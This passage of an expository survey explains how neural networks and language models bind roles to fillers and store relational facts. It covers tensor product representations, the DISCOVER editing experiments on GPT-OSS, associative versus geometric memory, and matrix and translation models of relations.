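The fillers and roles in the equation come from the text, not from the network. The equation is also quite restrictive, because replacing one filler with another in a given role must change the vector by the same amount whatever the other fillers are, and a network need not behave this way.

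The first tests used small networks that manipulated lists of up to six letters. A list of names shows how the role schemes differ.

| Role scheme | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third |
| Right-to-left | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 2 after | 1 before, 1 after | 2 before, 0 after |
| Neighbours ("Wickelroles") | start and Ben | Ana and Cleo | Ben and end |
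| Bag-of-words | present | present | present |

Ten recurrent networks, which read a list one letter at a time, learned to reverse lists perfectly. With bidirectional roles, the equation's output could replace the vector for the whole list with at least 99.98% accuracy in every network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, left-to-right roles did poorly, and bag-of-words roles did very badly.

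McCoy and colleagues then tested four types of network on three tasks, which were copying a sequence of letters, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. Bidirectional roles averaged 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations and over 99% in the other eleven. The neighbour scheme did worse in every combination, although it had 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme had only 21, so a good fit did not come simply from having more adjustable numbers. When the networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, even the bag-of-words scheme fitted reasonably well.

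### Seven language models and the full stop

A language model has a hidden state for every token, so it isn't obvious which one should represent a sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the one at the full stop, the first token by which the model has processed the whole sentence. They studied Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b, at five depths in each.

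To check that the full stop's vector held the sentence, the researchers trained a separate small transformer to write out the preceding text from that vector alone. An output counted as correct only if every word was right. The decoder was always correct on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and it usually recovered over 85% of noun lists and over 50% of sentences with more varied grammar. When given the equation's vectors, it remained perfect on the simple sentences and did about as well on lists as with the original vectors.

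The more varied sentences made it possible to test word order and grammar separately. One scheme defined each word's role by its distance from each end of the sentence, and another by its grammatical position. The first fitted much better, even when the researchers trained the decoder to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to reflect word order more than syntax, though other tokens may hold more of the syntax.

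For these sentences, the decoder often did better with the equation's vectors than with the model's own. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, its accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model has a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the equation removes the noise. However, the equation receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore a word that the model's vector has lost. The higher score therefore doesn't measure what the model's vector contains.

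### Six tasks on GPT-OSS

The tests on full stops used a newly trained decoder, so they couldn't show whether the language models themselves use the structure. To test that, McCoy and colleagues gave six tasks to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

| Task | What the model has to do | Example of a role |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out a sum such as 7 + −6 × 3 | Second digit, negated, after a plus sign |
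| Syllogisms | Pick the conclusion that follows from two premises | Adjective on the second premise's predicate noun |
| Code execution | Give the result of calling a short function on a list | Second element of the list y |
| Passivization | Turn an active sentence into a passive one | Subject noun |
| Tense change | Put a past-tense sentence into the present | Adjective on the object noun |
| Question formation | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | Noun in a phrase attached to the subject |

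They replaced the hidden states at every layer for every token that could vary between prompts, but not for the fixed instructions and examples. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer from the substitutes. In the scheme that worked best, each token's hidden state holds that token and all the earlier ones. Each role pairs the earlier word's position with the current token's position. For example, at "poet" in "The spy helped the poet", the role that "spy" fills pairs subject noun with object noun.

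With this scheme, the average accuracy after replacement stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token encodes only itself did worse, which suggests that the hidden states combine several words. The replacement test is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it removes any information about the prompt that the equation doesn't supply.

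However, the researchers had to supply the role scheme by hand, and it already contains a good deal of analysis. The arithmetic roles depend on which operators have appeared, and a hand-written parser assigns the grammatical roles. The result shows that GPT-OSS's vectors fit this scheme, but it does not show that a researcher could have discovered the scheme from the vectors alone. The fit also does not identify exactly how the vectors bind roles to fillers, because several other proposed methods are special cases of the same equation.

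GPT-OSS gets 76% of the syllogisms right by itself and about as many with the equation's vectors, though it may not get the same questions right both times. More importantly, the equation has terms for words in positions but none for the conclusion that follows from them, so GPT-OSS still has to derive that conclusion as it writes its answer. The experiment shows that the hidden states preserve the structure of the premises, but it doesn't show how the model reasons from them.

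### Editing one part of a structure

If the whole vector is a sum of bindings, we should be able to change one binding without changing the others. In the two-number example, let Cleo be (0, 2). Subtracting Ben ⊗ object from the first sum and adding Cleo ⊗ object gives a grid with rows (2, 0) and (3, 2). Unbinding it returns Ana as the subject and Cleo as the object.

McCoy and colleagues made edits like this to GPT-OSS's hidden states, using the filler and role vectors that DISCOVER had found. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, the model's answer changed as predicted an average of 90.3% of the time. For −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should move the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time.

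Other edits kept the words and changed their roles. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists, and the model then behaved as if it had read the altered sentence. In the tense task, this worked for 98.0% of adjectives, 89.2% of prepositional phrases and 95.8% of relative clauses. When the researchers edited only the affected word's token, changing the word still mostly worked, but changing its role was much less successful. The model seems to store a word's identity mainly at the word's own token and to spread information about its role over later tokens.

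These edits might have worked by changing a word's position rather than its grammatical role. A follow-up experiment compared edits that matched the sentence's structure with edits that matched only its word order. In most conditions, the edits that matched only word order almost never worked, but in one condition with relative clauses they succeeded 53% of the time.

The parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found are a reason to be cautious about any successful intervention. DISCOVER is less exposed to this problem than methods that search for a change with the desired effect, because the researchers fit its equation only to reproduce hidden states, never to change an answer.

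### Pairs that DISCOVER had not seen

The edits could also succeed if GPT-OSS had unrelated vectors for "spy as subject" and "spy as object". Subtracting one and adding the other would work just as well, and DISCOVER could memorise a list of such pairs.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the equation. For example, they might leave out every case of the letter C in third position, but include C in other positions and other letters in third position. If the network's vector for each pair were unrelated to the others, the equation could not predict the vectors for the missing pairs.

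The baseline favors that alternative by assuming that all the pairs that weren't withheld are known. If a list contains n withheld pairs, someone who knew the others could put those letters in place and then guess how to arrange the remaining n. Only one of the n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 arrangements is right, so the guess succeeds with probability 1/n!. That is 100% for one withheld pair, 50% for two, about 17% for three and about 4% for four, so only tests with several withheld pairs are informative.

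When more pairs were withheld, DISCOVER scored well above this baseline in almost every case, including the full stops of all seven language models and five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. The exceptions were the GPT-OSS arithmetic task and one of the small letter networks. The researchers also tested the method on artificial codes whose construction they knew, and it generalised only when the code bound roles to fillers systematically.

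Combinations were withheld only from the equation, and the networks trained as usual. The test therefore shows that representations of familiar combinations have reusable parts, but it does not show that a network can handle a combination absent from its training.

### Probes and analogies from the same equation

If hidden states have this form, several established findings about them should follow. Zhang and McCoy (2026) derived some of these findings mathematically in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* and then tested the derivations.

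Analogies are the simplest case. Write E(Ana, Ben) for the vector of a sentence with Ana as subject and Ben as object. Replacing Ben with Cleo changes it by W((Cleo − Ben) ⊗ object), and nothing in that expression depends on the subject. The same change therefore applies to a sentence about Dara:

E(Ana, Cleo) − E(Ana, Ben) = E(Dara, Cleo) − E(Dara, Ben)

Unbinding can be used to build a linear probe. The probe reverses W as far as possible, multiplies the result by the unbinding vector for a role, and compares the product with each known filler. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single matrix that doesn't need to be trained as a probe. A subject probe and an object probe built this way use the same filler vectors and differ only in the role they unbind.

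Zhang and McCoy tested this on networks that copied or reversed number sequences, and on three language models and three sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. The sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef". Analogies built from the equation were at least as accurate as ordinary ones, and the constructed probes largely matched trained ones. Both kinds of probe did worse for some positions in the number sequences, even though vectors computed from the equation could replace the networks' own almost perfectly. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the structure is missing.

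The analogies are equally consistent with tensor products and a list of separate pairs, because "Cleo as object" minus "Ben as object" is a fixed difference even if every pair has its own vector. The reuse of fillers across probes is better evidence for tensor products, as is an exploratory test in which the equation generalised to withheld pairs. All the sentences shared one template, so the derivation hasn't been tested on much grammatical variety.

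### Tags, positions and cells in a prompt

A transformer can keep each name at its own token and mark which tokens belong together, so it doesn't have to fit a whole prompt into one vector. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2024), Feng and Steinhardt found evidence for such marks, which they called binding IDs, in the larger Pythia and LLaMA models.

On this account, when a model reads "Ana lives in Lima. Ben lives in Oslo.", it adds one tag vector to the hidden states for Ana and Lima and a different one to those for Ben and Oslo. To answer where Ana lives, it retrieves the city with the same tag as Ana. Swapping the two cities' tags should therefore make the model answer Oslo for Ana and Lima for Ben, and interventions of this kind had the expected effect.

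Addition is enough here because each token has its own vector. If the model added the two people's vectors together, (Ana + t₁) + (Ben + t₂) would equal (Ana + t₂) + (Ben + t₁), and the tags would no longer show which person belongs with which city. Multiplication is necessary when one vector has to hold several bindings, as the vector at a full stop does.

A model can also find a partner without a tag. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2026), by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, distinguishes three ways of answering "Who loves soup?" after a list of people and foods. If soup is in the second pair, a positional mechanism retrieves the second person. A lexical mechanism uses the word "soup" to find the person bound to it. A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that comes from the person's token and leads back to it. In tests on nine models and ten tasks, the positional mechanism became unreliable in the middle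 of longer lists, and the models compensated with the other two. A model that combined all three agreed with the language models' predictions about 95% of the time.

When a prompt gives several facts about each person, such as where Ana and Ben live and what they eat, one tag per person doesn't separate the city from the food. A cell-based code treats the text as a table with a row for each person and a column for each relation, and gives each cell its own address. This is closely related to binding by multiplication. If the row vector and the column vector each have a single 1 and are otherwise 0, their outer product is a grid with a 1 in exactly one cell.

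These accounts and the DISCOVER experiments on GPT-OSS concern knowledge given in the prompt. None of them explains how a model binds Ana to Ben in its weights when the prompt mentions only one of the two names.

### Do the parts do any causal work?

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin, 1990) argues that the constituents in Smolensky's scheme cannot explain why thought is systematic, because they are not actually present and so cannot cause anything. A tensor product representation is compositional only in van Gelder's functional sense, so it need not contain copies of its constituents. In the two-number example, the network holds the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 3, and no row or column of the grid is Ana's pattern (2, 1).

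The grid can be broken up in other ways. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same four numbers would encode (3, 4) as the subject and (1, 3) as the object. Calling Ana a constituent might therefore seem to be only an observer's choice.

The interventions address that last worry well, because different ways of breaking up the grid predict different effects. Suppose an editor wrongly assumes that the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and tries to replace Ben with Cleo. The edited grid has rows (3, 0) and (4, 2). A network that uses the original roles will retrieve Cleo as the object, but the edit will also change the subject from Ana to (3, 2). GPT-OSS usually responded as predicted, which is evidence that its processing depends on something close to the parts DISCOVER found.

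This meets the main objection if a constituent has a causal role whenever changing it changes the output in a systematic way. Fodor and McLaughlin also required a physical instance of the constituent that a process can act on, which the experiments don't show. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that GPT-OSS is a Classical symbol system. Nearly one in ten of the edits failed, which they take as a sign that networks only approximate symbolic structure, although some of the failures could come from errors in the fitted equation.

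Fodor and McLaughlin also renewed the 1988 demand for a mechanism that guarantees systematicity, and DISCOVER doesn't provide one. Nothing in a transformer's design forces it to bind roles and fillers in a reusable way. The small networks that learned to sort letters kept much less of the original order because their task didn't require it.

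## How does training store facts in the weights?

When a prompt mentions only Ana, the link to Ben has to come from the weights. Training builds that link gradually, with a small change to the weights each time the text states that Ana is a parent of Ben. For a weight matrix W that turns an input x into an output Wx, the change from one example is

ΔW = η (δ ⊗ x)

Here η is the small step size, and δ is the direction of change in the matrix's output that makes "Ben" more likely. Each example therefore adds an outer product to the matrix, the same operation that binds a filler to a role in a tensor product representation. When a later input x′ reaches the matrix, this example contributes η δ (x · x′) to the output. The more x′ resembles the original input, the more the output moves towards "Ben".

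The formula applies to many matrices at once, and training also adjusts the vectors that the model looks up for "Ana" and "Ben". We therefore can't tell from the formula which parts of the model will store the fact, or in what form.

### From the name to the answer

Research from 2020 to 2023 produced what became the standard picture of recall. It began with the feed-forward step, xᵢ ← xᵢ + B f(A xᵢ), which can also be written as a sum:

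xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σₖ f(aₖ · xᵢ) bₖ

The vector aₖ is a row of A, and bₖ is the matching column of B. Each row acts as a key that measures how well the hidden state fits some pattern. The layer then adds the matching column, called the value, in proportion to the fit. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) found that keys correlated with patterns in the training text that people could recognise. The values raised the probability of tokens likely to follow those patterns, particularly in the upper layers. On this reading, a layer could store the fact about Ana with a key that fits "Ana" and a value that favours "Ben".

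In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the whole process of recalling a fact in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked parts of the computation to see which ones mattered, and described recall in three steps.

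1. The early layers enrich the subject. At the last token of the name, the feed-forward steps add many things the model has learned about that subject.
2. Attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, the last token attends to the subject and extracts the attribute that the relation calls for.

To examine the enrichment, the researchers converted the subject's hidden state into a ranking of tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the early feed-forward updates in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

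Experiments that blocked attention show the order of the other two steps. Blocking the last token's attention to the relation's words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking its attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. The critical layers for the relation came before those for the subject. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention update to the last token had the correct answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. The answer ranked far lower in the subject's own vector, at about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

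### What later work revised

By 2023, there was evidence that attention heads also store facts, rather than only moving information out of the feed-forward layers. Geva and colleagues found that 30.2% of successful extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, involved an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. They also pointed to work by Hase and others, who had changed what a model recalled by editing weights outside the layers where other methods had located the fact. A layer can therefore matter for recall without being the only place where the fact is stored.

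The model must also combine the tokens of a multi-token name before it can look up facts about the person. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes experiments by Nanda and others on the names of athletes. Attention heads in the first layers add the parts of the name together at its last token. Feed-forward layers then turn the result into a vector from which later heads can easily read the athlete's sport.

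*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) revised the account of extraction. Some attention heads attend mainly to the subject and bring in its attributes, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. Others attend mainly to the relation and bring in many answers of the right type, and mixed heads do both. For "Ana is a parent of", the subject heads might raise the scores of Ben, Ana's home town and her job, while the relation heads raise the scores of a range of people's names. Both groups raise Ben's score, so it ends up the highest. A correct answer can thus come from adding several partial cues, without any single component looking up the whole triple.

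### A lookup table made of outer products

None of this settles what the weights contain. The most common theoretical answer is an associative memory, an idea from older research on neural computation. It treats each item's embedding (the vector that the model looks up for its token) as an arbitrary label, and the weights as a table of which labels go together. For the two facts about Ana, Ben and Cleo, the table is

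W = Ben ⊗ Ana + Cleo ⊗ Ben

Multiplying W by a parent's vector should return the child. For Ben, the result is

W Ben = (Ben · Ben) Cleo + (Ana · Ben) Ben

The term with Cleo is the right answer, and the other term is crosstalk from Ana's fact. Like the interference between overlapping roles, this crosstalk disappears only if the two vectors are at right angles. The three-number patterns from the first section, Ana (1, 1, 0), Ben (0, 1, 1) and Cleo (1, 0, 1), are not at right angles, so each lookup returns a mixture. The dot product of that mixture with each person's pattern gives that person's score.

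| Whose child? | W returns | Ana's score | Ben's score | Cleo's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | (2, 1, 3) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Cleo | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The two stored facts still score highest, by a small margin. The text names no child for Cleo, but the matrix returns scores for her too, and these consist entirely of crosstalk.

Using vectors with more dimensions reduces the problem. Two random vectors of length one in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, so each unrelated pair in the table changes a wrong candidate's score by about 1/d. The signs are random, so M pairs add up to about √M/d. The correct score is about 1, so errors become common only as M approaches d², the number of entries in the matrix. Ignoring logarithmic factors, capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers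 via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) applies this view to both attention and feed-forward weights. It also cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which the number of facts a transformer could memorise grew almost linearly with its number of parameters.

Training can also easily produce an associative memory. If the embeddings stay fixed and the objective simply rewards a high score for each stated pair, one gradient step from W = 0 adds every required outer product.

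### Single links and the shape of the whole graph

Training doesn't normally keep embeddings fixed, and related items can end up with related vectors. Suppose Ana is (1, 0), Ben is (0.8, 0.6) and Cleo is (0.28, 0.96). The dot product is 0.8 for Ana and Ben and for Ben and Cleo, so both stated pairs score highly without any table between the vectors. Ana and Cleo score 0.28, although no sentence linked them. An unrelated person whose vector lay in other dimensions would score 0 with all three. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) call this geometric memory in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They define it as storage in which the score for any two items reflects how close they are in the whole graph of facts, even if the two never appeared together.

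Some orderly arrangements lack this property. With the codes (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), neighbouring codes overlap, but the first and last score 0 against each other, as they would in a lookup table.

Their main experiment used a graph called a path-star, which resembles a family tree in which one founder has thousands of children and each descendant has exactly one child, down to the last generation. The graphs had 5,000 or 10,000 lines of descent, each five to ten people long, counting the founder. The training data included every parent-child link in both directions. For 75% of the lines, it also included examples of the task, which was to write out a line from the founder down, given its last descendant. The researchers tested the model on the remaining lines.

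The first name after the founder is the hard part, because the model has to choose among thousands of children. On the largest graphs, a random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts. After that, each person has only one child. To isolate the hard part, the researchers trained some models to produce only that first name. On graphs of up to 50,000 people, a 12-layer transformer reached accuracy as high as 100% on lines it had never seen in full. Mamba, a network without attention, also succeeded.

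If the model stored facts as a lookup table, this result would be very surprising. The model would have to look up the last descendant's parent, then that person's parent, and so on for up to ten generations, with no feedback on the intermediate steps. The number of possible sequences of operations grows exponentially with the length of the line, and a nearly correct sequence gets no more credit than a completely wrong one. Models with frozen embeddings did fail. Models that received the graph in the prompt also failed, staying at chance even with only 2, 10 or 20 lines. In this task, models could make the inference from knowledge stored in their weights but not from knowledge given in the prompt.

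The embeddings explain the success. The last descendant's vector was closer to the vector of the first child in the same line than to those of the first children in other lines, so the model only had to find the nearest of the founder's children instead of going back through many generations. The pattern also appeared in models trained only on single links, and after some training on the hard name alone, these models also did well on unseen lines.

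### Four explanations that fail

A lookup table would have fitted the single links just as well, so something in training must favour the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible causes.

Models trained on links alone still developed the geometry, so it does not require training on questions about whole lines. Lack of room for a table does not seem to explain the geometry either. At a width of about 400, a single square matrix has 160,000 entries, which is enough for most of the large graphs by the d² estimate. On small graphs, the same networks could memorise every link when their embeddings were frozen, which forced them to use a table. The geometry also survived without weight decay and dropout, two common techniques that discourage brute-force memorisation.

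On the small graphs, the table was much easier to learn than the geometry. A wide network with frozen embeddings learned the table in two training steps, while the geometry took 100 or more to form. The geometry is also not much more compact. A family tree has one fewer link than it has people, so listing the links takes about as much space as giving each person a position. The researchers calculate that for sparse graphs like these, the table is at most twice as complex as the geometry, whether they measure complexity in bits or by the size of the weights.

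They have a partial explanation of where the information about distant relatives comes from. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. A symmetric matrix like this can be broken into orthogonal patterns eₖ, called eigenvectors, each with a strength λₖ:

A = Σₖ λₖ (eₖ ⊗ eₖ)

The matrix A^ℓ counts the ℓ-step routes between each pair. It has the same patterns as A, but their strengths change from λₖ to λₖ^ℓ. A pattern twice as strong as another in A is 1,024 times as strong after ten steps. The strongest patterns therefore carry most of the information about long routes, so embeddings that keep only those patterns reflect distant connections. Training on single links produced embeddings of this kind in a very simple network with no room for a table, even when the network had far more dimensions than it needed. It remains unexplained why a transformer, which can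 use a table, also moves towards the geometry.

Its geometry was also less tidy than the simple network's, which the researchers attribute to a mixture of the two kinds of memory. The balance between them depends on training choices. In one small network, larger random starting values for the embeddings and a low learning rate produced a pure lookup table. These tests all used artificial graphs and fairly small models, and the researchers say it is far from obvious that the results extend to natural language.

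### Subjects as sums of their attributes

Family lines have a structure that embeddings can reflect. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied facts with no pattern. For each of R relations, they randomly matched each of N subjects with a different attribute from a shared pool of N.

A one-layer transformer can provably recall all N × R facts if each subject's embedding contains the answers to questions about that subject. In the proof, every attribute has a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each +1 or −1, and a subject's embedding lists the codes of its R attributes in order. Ana's embedding might contain the code for her child, then her home town, then her job. This is a tensor product representation with relations as roles and attributes as fillers, and it is one way a model could bind Ana to Ben when the prompt mentions only Ana.

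The feed-forward layer then only has to choose a block. If the prompt asks for relation j, the layer computes a penalty p = 2|j − r| for each block r and replaces every entry v in it with

max(v − p, 0) − max(−v − p, 0)

The formula returns v in the requested block, where p is 0. In every other block, p is at least 2, so both terms are 0 and the formula returns 0. These weights contain no facts about Ana or anyone else.

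The embedding needs 6R log₂ N + 1 numbers. The logarithm appears because each extra binary entry doubles the number of possible codes, so squaring the number of subjects only doubles the length of a code. The factor of 6 keeps the codes far enough apart. Every subject still needs its own row in the embedding table, so the total number of parameters is similar to that of a lookup table in the other weights.

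Training produced solutions of this type. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the proof's construction needs 1,153 dimensions, but trained models memorised everything with 128. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, the models needed 512. In tests with eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects, the required dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects for learned embeddings. For frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects or its square root, depending on the width of the feed-forward layer.

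In the trained models, the attributes shared dimensions instead of occupying separate blocks, an arrangement known as superposition. A separate linear map for each relation could still recover the right attribute almost perfectly. Changing one attribute in a subject's vector usually changed the answer for that relation but not for the others.

The strongest evidence that the feed-forward layer was a selector came from giving the model new facts. The researchers froze a trained model, assigned every subject a new random attribute, and used the linear maps to compute embeddings encoding these new facts. Without further training, the model answered many questions about them correctly, whereas a layer that had stored the old pairs could have done no better than chance.

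The most common mistake among models too small to store all the facts was to give the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation. For example, a model might answer a question about Ana's child with Ana's home town.

| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that gave another attribute of the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
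| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

A random wrong answer would be of this type only 0.37% of the time. Frozen models made such errors far less often at similar accuracy, so these errors help show which kind of memory a model uses.

The evidence from large language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on three Llama and Qwen models, using facts from Wikipedia that the models had already learned. Given only the subject's hidden state, the probes ranked the answer's first token highest in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. They worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers, which fits the earlier finding that models add information about a subject as they process it. However, the researchers did not test whether the models use the information the probes found.

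### What follows for facts the text never stated

The accounts make different predictions about Ana and Cleo, whom the training text never mentions together. In a pure associative memory, the table holds nothing about the pair except crosstalk. To answer a question about Cleo's grandparent, the model has to chain the two stored facts when it gets the question, which is a separate ability from storing them.

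Ravfogel and colleagues' account also doesn't address whether training stores facts that follow from the ones it teaches. A subject's embedding holds the attributes that training required, and random facts imply nothing about one another. If no training example asked for a grandparent, nothing in training would lead the embedding to encode one. The selector does make further facts of a familiar type easy to learn. Once a new person's embedding encodes their child, home town and job, the model can retrieve them with no change to the feed-forward layer.

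Only geometric memory, in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' sense, makes stated facts carry information about unstated ones, and that information is approximate and incomplete. It could lead a model to connect people whose vectors merely ended up close together, a risk the researchers raise. In the path-star experiments, the models needed examples of the task before they could use closeness to answer questions. A plain dot product is also the same in both directions, so a score of 0.28 for Ana and Cleo can indicate that they are related at one remove, but not which of them is the grandparent.

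## What form does a relation take inside the model?

A dot product is the same in either order, so something else in the model has to record who is whose parent. Researchers studying relations have mostly used three forms for this. In each, s is the subject's vector and o is the object's.

A translation adds a fixed vector for the relation:

o = s + r

A linear map multiplies the subject by a matrix for the relation:

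o = M s

A bilinear score takes both people and returns a number, which should be high if the fact is true:

score = o · (M s)

Transformers already compute bilinear scores. The attention score (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) equals xᵢ · (QᵀK xⱼ), where Qᵀ is the transpose of Q (Q with its rows and columns swapped), so QᵀK serves as M.

### Translations

Translations represent a single line of descent well. If Ana is at (0, 0), Ben at (1, 0) and Cleo at (2, 0), the vector (1, 0) can represent "parent of". Reversing the vector gives "child of", which leads from Ben back to Ana. Adding the original vector twice gives "grandparent of", which leads from Ana to Cleo.

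Symmetric relations are a problem when a relation is represented as a vector r added to the subject's vector. If Ana is married to Eli, then Eli = Ana + r and Ana = Eli + r. Substituting the first into the second gives Ana = Ana + 2r, so r must be zero and Ana and Eli must have the same vector. A parent with two children causes a similar problem. If r now stands for "parent of" and Ben and Dara are both Ana's children, both equal Ana + r, so they have the same vector too. A trained model only has to satisfy these equations approximately, so it can give siblings similar vectors instead of identical ones, but it can't fit the relation well and also keep them far apart.

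Translations also lose the order of relations in a chain, because p + t = t + p. If t stands for "teacher of", the person whom Ana's child teaches gets the same vector as the child of the person whom Ana teaches. *SMART* (Amouzouvi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from company ownership. If one company controls a second, which owns a third, the first has voting rights in the third. If the first owns the second, which controls the third, it doesn't necessarily. Rotating vectors in a plane would solve the problem with marriage, since two half-turns lead back to the start. But rotations in a plane also commute, so they can't distinguish the two company structures either.

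### Matrices for Ana, Ben and Cleo

Let Ana be (1, 0, 0), Ben (0, 1, 0) and Cleo (0, 0, 1). The matrix for "parent of" is the sum of outer products that served as a lookup table in the previous section:

P = Ben ⊗ Ana + Cleo ⊗ Ben

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Third row | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, "parent of" | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Ana to Ben, Ben to Cleo |
| Pᵀ, "child of" | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Ben to Ana, Cleo to Ben |
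| P², "grandparent of" | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Ana to Cleo |

The last two matrices can be computed from P, so they don't need separate storage. The code can also be distributed instead of local. The vectors (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 spread each person over all three units and give the same results, because they also have length one and are at right angles to one another.

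A matrix can represent marriage without giving both spouses the same vector. The matrix Eli ⊗ Ana + Ana ⊗ Eli equals its own transpose and maps each spouse to the other. Matrices also preserve the order in which relations are chained, because for two relation matrices T and P, the products TP and PT usually differ.

If Ana has two children, Ben and Dara, the linear map returns Ben + Dara, which is not the vector of either child. A bilinear score handles this better because it compares the sum with one candidate at a time and gives both children a score of 1. Another remedy is to apply a matrix to each side. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) counts a relation as linearly encoded if two matrices L and R exist such that L s = R o exactly when the pair is related. R can then map siblings to the same vector even though their own vectors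 differ. The definition still fails for half-siblings. If Ana is a parent of both Ben and Dara, then R Ben = R Dara. If Eli is a parent of Ben only, then L Eli = R Ben = R Dara, which wrongly makes him Dara's parent.

| Property | Translation | Linear map | Bilinear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | −r | Mᵀ, for orthonormal vectors | Mᵀ, for any vectors |
| Symmetric relation | Only r = 0 | M = Mᵀ | M = Mᵀ |
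| Chain of two relations | Sum of the vectors | Product of the matrices | Product, for orthonormal vectors |
| Order of the chain | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Several objects | All get the same vector | Returns their sum | Scores each one separately |

### Overlapping vectors

These matrix results are exact when the people's vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two are at right angles. The reason is visible when P is multiplied by itself:

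P² = (Ben · Ben) Cleo ⊗ Ana + (Ana · Ben) Ben ⊗ Ana + (Ana · Cleo) Ben ⊗ Ben + (Ben · Cleo) Cleo ⊗ Ben

Only the first term is the grandparent fact, and the other three are crosstalk. The overlapping patterns from the first section, Ana (1, 1, 0), Ben (0, 1, 1) and Cleo (1, 0, 1), give these scores:

| Question | Ana's score | Ben's score | Cleo's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ana's child? | 3 | 5 | 4 |
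| Who is Ana's grandchild? | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Who is Ben's grandchild? | 7 | 10 | 11 |

Cleo still scores highest on the second question, but the runner-up's score has risen from 80% to 85% of hers. Nobody in the family is a right answer to the third question, yet Cleo scores almost as high on it as she does for the true fact about Ana. A different matrix could chain these facts exactly, since the three patterns are linearly independent, but its transpose would no longer return the parents' own vectors. That option is also unavailable once there are more people than dimensions.

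Overlap between vectors does not affect the inverse of a relation under a bilinear score, because o · (M s) = s · (Mᵀ o) for any vectors. Ben's score as Ana's child under P and Ana's score as Ben's parent under Pᵀ are both 5. This only helps a model that uses Pᵀ for "child of". If the model learns a separate matrix for that relation, the two scores need not agree.

### From family trees to knowledge graphs

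In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network to complete facts about two family trees. The network learned distributed codes for the people, and these codes included features he had not specified, such as each person's generation.

Alberto Paccanaro and Hinton later represented relations explicitly in a method called linear relational embedding. According to *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), the method learns from triples and represents each concept as a vector of n numbers and each relation as an n × n matrix. Mikolov and others popularized the additive form in 2013, when they found that differences between word vectors corresponded to relations such as male to female and country to capital.

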